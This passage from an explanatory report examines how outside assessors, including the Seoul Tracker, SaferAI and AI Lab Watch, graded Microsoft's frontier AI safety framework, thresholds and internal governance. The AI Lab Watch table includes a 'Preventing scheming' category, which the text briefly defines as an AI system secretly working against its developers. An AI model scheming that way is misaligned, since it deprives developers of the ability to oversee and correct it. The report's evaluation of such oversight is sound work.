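Commitment VI also requires sufficient resources, but there is little public evidence on this point. Microsoft reported that its responsible AI community, which includes more than the people who review products, grew from 350 members to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. In the governance chapters of its next two reports, Microsoft describes how the community is organised but gives no new total or budget. Generative AI cases have almost doubled since 2024, and without a headcount outsiders cannot tell whether each case now gets less attention. Microsoft has automated part of the work, which may have offset the increase in cases.

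The framework is subject to internal audit, but Microsoft reports no audit of it in those chapters. Companies rarely publish their internal audits, so the absence of a reported audit does not suggest that the auditors have neglected the framework. The closest thing to a published outside check is the certification Microsoft obtained in early 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An independent body confirmed that Microsoft had suitable procedures for developing and running those two products, but it did not audit how the company decides to release frontier models.

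In 2026, Microsoft again described regular contact with the board committee that follows its responsible AI work, but it did not say whether the committee had discussed the framework or any particular model.

Microsoft also updated its whistleblower policy and procedures during the year, partly to deal with concerns about AI. It does not say in that passage how many employees have raised them or what happened afterwards. Even a published figure of zero would be hard to interpret, since employees might have had no concerns or been afraid to report them. The public learned of the India test because a former OpenAI employee spoke to a newspaper.

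## How did the Seoul Tracker and other assessors grade Microsoft?

Microsoft discloses little about how it decides on releases, so outside assessors have graded it mainly on what it has published. Four assessors released results in 2025, ranging from a pass on every part of the Seoul promise to a score of 3 per cent. Only one scored internal governance separately.

### The Seoul Tracker's verdict

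The Midas Project is a nonprofit, founded in early 2024, that monitors AI companies and publicly presses them when it thinks they have fallen short. It is funded by donations, and most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. It says it takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from their leaders.

Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, launched the Seoul Tracker on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit and the deadline for publishing a safety framework. The tracker shows whether each of the sixteen original signatories did what it promised across five components, using the verdicts fulfilled, partial and unfulfilled. It also gives each company a letter grade for quality.

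Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced in a press release that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not fulfilled every component. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, lists six companies as meeting the commitments in full, four as meeting them partially and six as falling short.

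The six Fs probably went to companies that had published no framework. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

A secondary listing of the tracker's results shows Microsoft as "Fulfilled", which would make it one of the six that passed on every component. Neither the press release nor the ITU's summary includes Microsoft's letter grade. It cannot have been higher than B-, and an F is very unlikely for a company that met every component, so the grade was probably between B- and D.

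The Midas Project's pass is somewhat credible, since a campaigning watchdog has little reason to flatter Microsoft, but it's doubtful that the pass covers Commitment VI. The Midas Project describes the Seoul promise as one to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies, which is roughly the subject of Commitments I to V. Those five commitments may be the five components it graded, in which case Microsoft got no separate grade for accountability. If accountability was one of the components, Microsoft passed it, as did five other companies. The press release does not mention the Office of Responsible AI, the Responsible AI Standard or the Deployment Safety Board, so it is not evidence that Microsoft passed because of them.

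Timing also limits the verdict. Microsoft published its framework in February 2025, less than three weeks before the Midas Project issued the press release. That was enough time to check whether the document contained what Microsoft had promised to write, but hardly enough to check whether Microsoft followed it. The ITU's phrase "fully met the commitments" therefore goes beyond what anyone could have known that month.

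### Fulfilling a promise with a mediocre policy

Even Anthropic received only a B-, so the grades depended on more than whether a company had published the required document. The press release mainly criticizes the risk thresholds, which it calls "vague and non-comprehensive" at every company, and it names OpenAI and Microsoft as examples.

Microsoft set a threshold, as Commitment II calls for, by defining a high-risk model as one that gives an attacker "meaningful uplift." A grader who checked only for a threshold would give Microsoft credit, but one who judged its quality would ask whether two competent testers would reach the same rating from the same results. The testers might disagree about Rowan, the invented model. One could call its help to the junior programmer meaningful because the attack worked, while the other could point out that the programmer needed three weeks and a lot of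 luck.

In their study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness using a more formal method. They looked for a stated risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on this. The study recommends turning the tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions, in which a given test result triggers a specific standard of protection. To use invented numbers for Rowan, if novices using the model completed more than one in ten of a fixed set of attacks, the safeguards would have to block at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get that help. The company would also have to show why this keeps the risk within its tolerance.

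Microsoft can reasonably defend imprecise thresholds on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to convert a test score into a probability of a successful attack on a power grid, so a precise threshold could still be wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept that leaving room for discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But discretion weakens accountability, because a company with a loose threshold can nearly always argue that a model has not crossed it.

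A threshold can be so vague that setting it fails to keep the promise. The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, and if nobody can do that, the company arguably hasn't set one. The Midas Project was therefore generous, at least to Microsoft, in treating vagueness as a matter of quality. Johnston himself questioned whether policies with certain disclaimers really fulfilled a commitment. Posting as tylerjohnston on the forum LessWrong, he objected that Meta had limited its security measures to what was "commercially practicable", and that Google had said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

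The release rule in Microsoft's framework has no exception that broad, but the framework is loose at an earlier step, the judgement of whether a model is high risk.

Johnston asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and invited corrections. He called the tracker "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. He saw little urgency and thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were. Some people had hoped that companies would compete to have the best safety policy, or that the policies would serve as experiments from which regulators could pick the best ideas.

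Microsoft does not appear to have replied to the grade in public, and the press release quotes no response from the company.

### SaferAI's scores for governance

SaferAI's study has the closest thing to a grade on Commitment VI, because risk governance is one of its four dimensions. The assessors scored every company on 65 weighted criteria, for a total of 780 scores. They supported each score with quotations from the company's framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company that disputes a score can find the exact line it disagrees with, which it couldn't do with a single letter grade.

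The overall scores run from Cohere's 8 per cent to Anthropic's 34, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Dimension | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

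Governance has by far the largest gap. The paper suggests this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to invent good methods of risk analysis for AI. If so, the defence for vague thresholds doesn't apply to governance, because a company needs no new science to write down who can veto a release.

Microsoft's governance score lies between Cohere's 7 per cent and Anthropic's 49 per cent. The criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, and Microsoft's 2025 text has something on most of these. Stelling and colleagues complain that companies often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Microsoft does at least state who has the final say. It scored 25 per cent on having an executive risk officer, when the median was zero and only Anthropic documented a post close to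 what the assessors wanted. The partial credit may be for the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who has no stated role in individual releases. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, so Microsoft's brief mention of internal audit probably earned it some credit.

Scoring only the framework's text probably undervalues Microsoft's governance, because the text doesn't mention the Office of Responsible AI, the Responsible AI Standard or the Deployment Safety Board. Anthropic gets credit for its Responsible Scaling Officer because the role is included in its policy. Microsoft could raise its score by copying a few paragraphs from its transparency reports into the framework, without changing its practices.

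Spelling out the Office's role in releases in the framework would do more than satisfy graders. Microsoft would then have to revise a public policy to reduce that role, whereas it can leave the Office out of next year's transparency report without revising anything. Under California's law, a promise in the framework also has legal weight that a description elsewhere lacks.

### A score of 73 per cent and a score of 3

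Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft about 73 per cent on the 2023 White House pledge, roughly 20 points above the average. That pledge included promises to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and study AI's risks to society, but it has no equivalent of Commitment VI. The score therefore shows that Microsoft disclosed a good deal about how it kept a different set of promises, and is at most indirect evidence about its Seoul commitment.

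AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard of seven AI companies, put Microsoft at 3 per cent in July 2025. Microsoft tied with xAI, behind Anthropic (27), Google DeepMind (21), OpenAI (17) and Meta (5), and ahead only of DeepSeek. The total is a weighted average of seven categories:

| Category | Weight | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 1% | 44% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 2% | 3% |
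| Boosting safety research | 14% | 15% | 68% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 3%* |
| Sharing information on risk | 8% | 0% | 35% |
| Planning | 6% | 1% | 14% |

\* Google DeepMind had the highest score in this category, 5 per cent.

Scheming here means an AI system secretly working against its developers. Safety research accounts for nearly three-quarters of Microsoft's total (14 per cent of 15 is 2.1 points, out of about 2.9). None of the seven categories is internal governance, so a company would gain no points directly from setting up an excellent release committee.

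Harsher marking by AI Lab Watch explains only part of the gap between Microsoft's score of 3 there and its 73 in the White House study. Comparing Microsoft with the top company on each scale helps allow for the difference in strictness. Microsoft scored almost nine-tenths as much as OpenAI in the White House study but about a ninth as much as Anthropic on AI Lab Watch, so the two must be measuring different things. The White House pledge covers a lot of work that a large software company does and writes about anyway. AI Lab Watch gives almost half its weight to risk assessment and scheming, where Microsoft had little to show in mid-2025. This is probably partly because Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI's frontier models at the time, and OpenAI was responsible for doing and publishing much of the testing of those models.

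SaferAI's percentages are on yet another scale, because it measures companies against standards from older high-risk industries rather than their own promises. A company could do everything it promised in Seoul and still score 20 per cent, because those promises require much less than an aviation regulator would.

### The version each assessor read

The Midas Project's February 2025 results and SaferAI's December 2025 study both concern the first version of Microsoft's framework, which was the only version until February 2026. AI Lab Watch's July 2025 score also predates the revision. Wang and colleagues scored conduct under the White House pledge, so the framework was not their main subject.

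Johnston said he planned to update the tracker as companies changed their policies, but the 2025 results cannot be applied to Microsoft's current text. A new grader might give the 2026 revision some credit for its change log. Stelling and colleagues wanted such logs because outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened promise without them.
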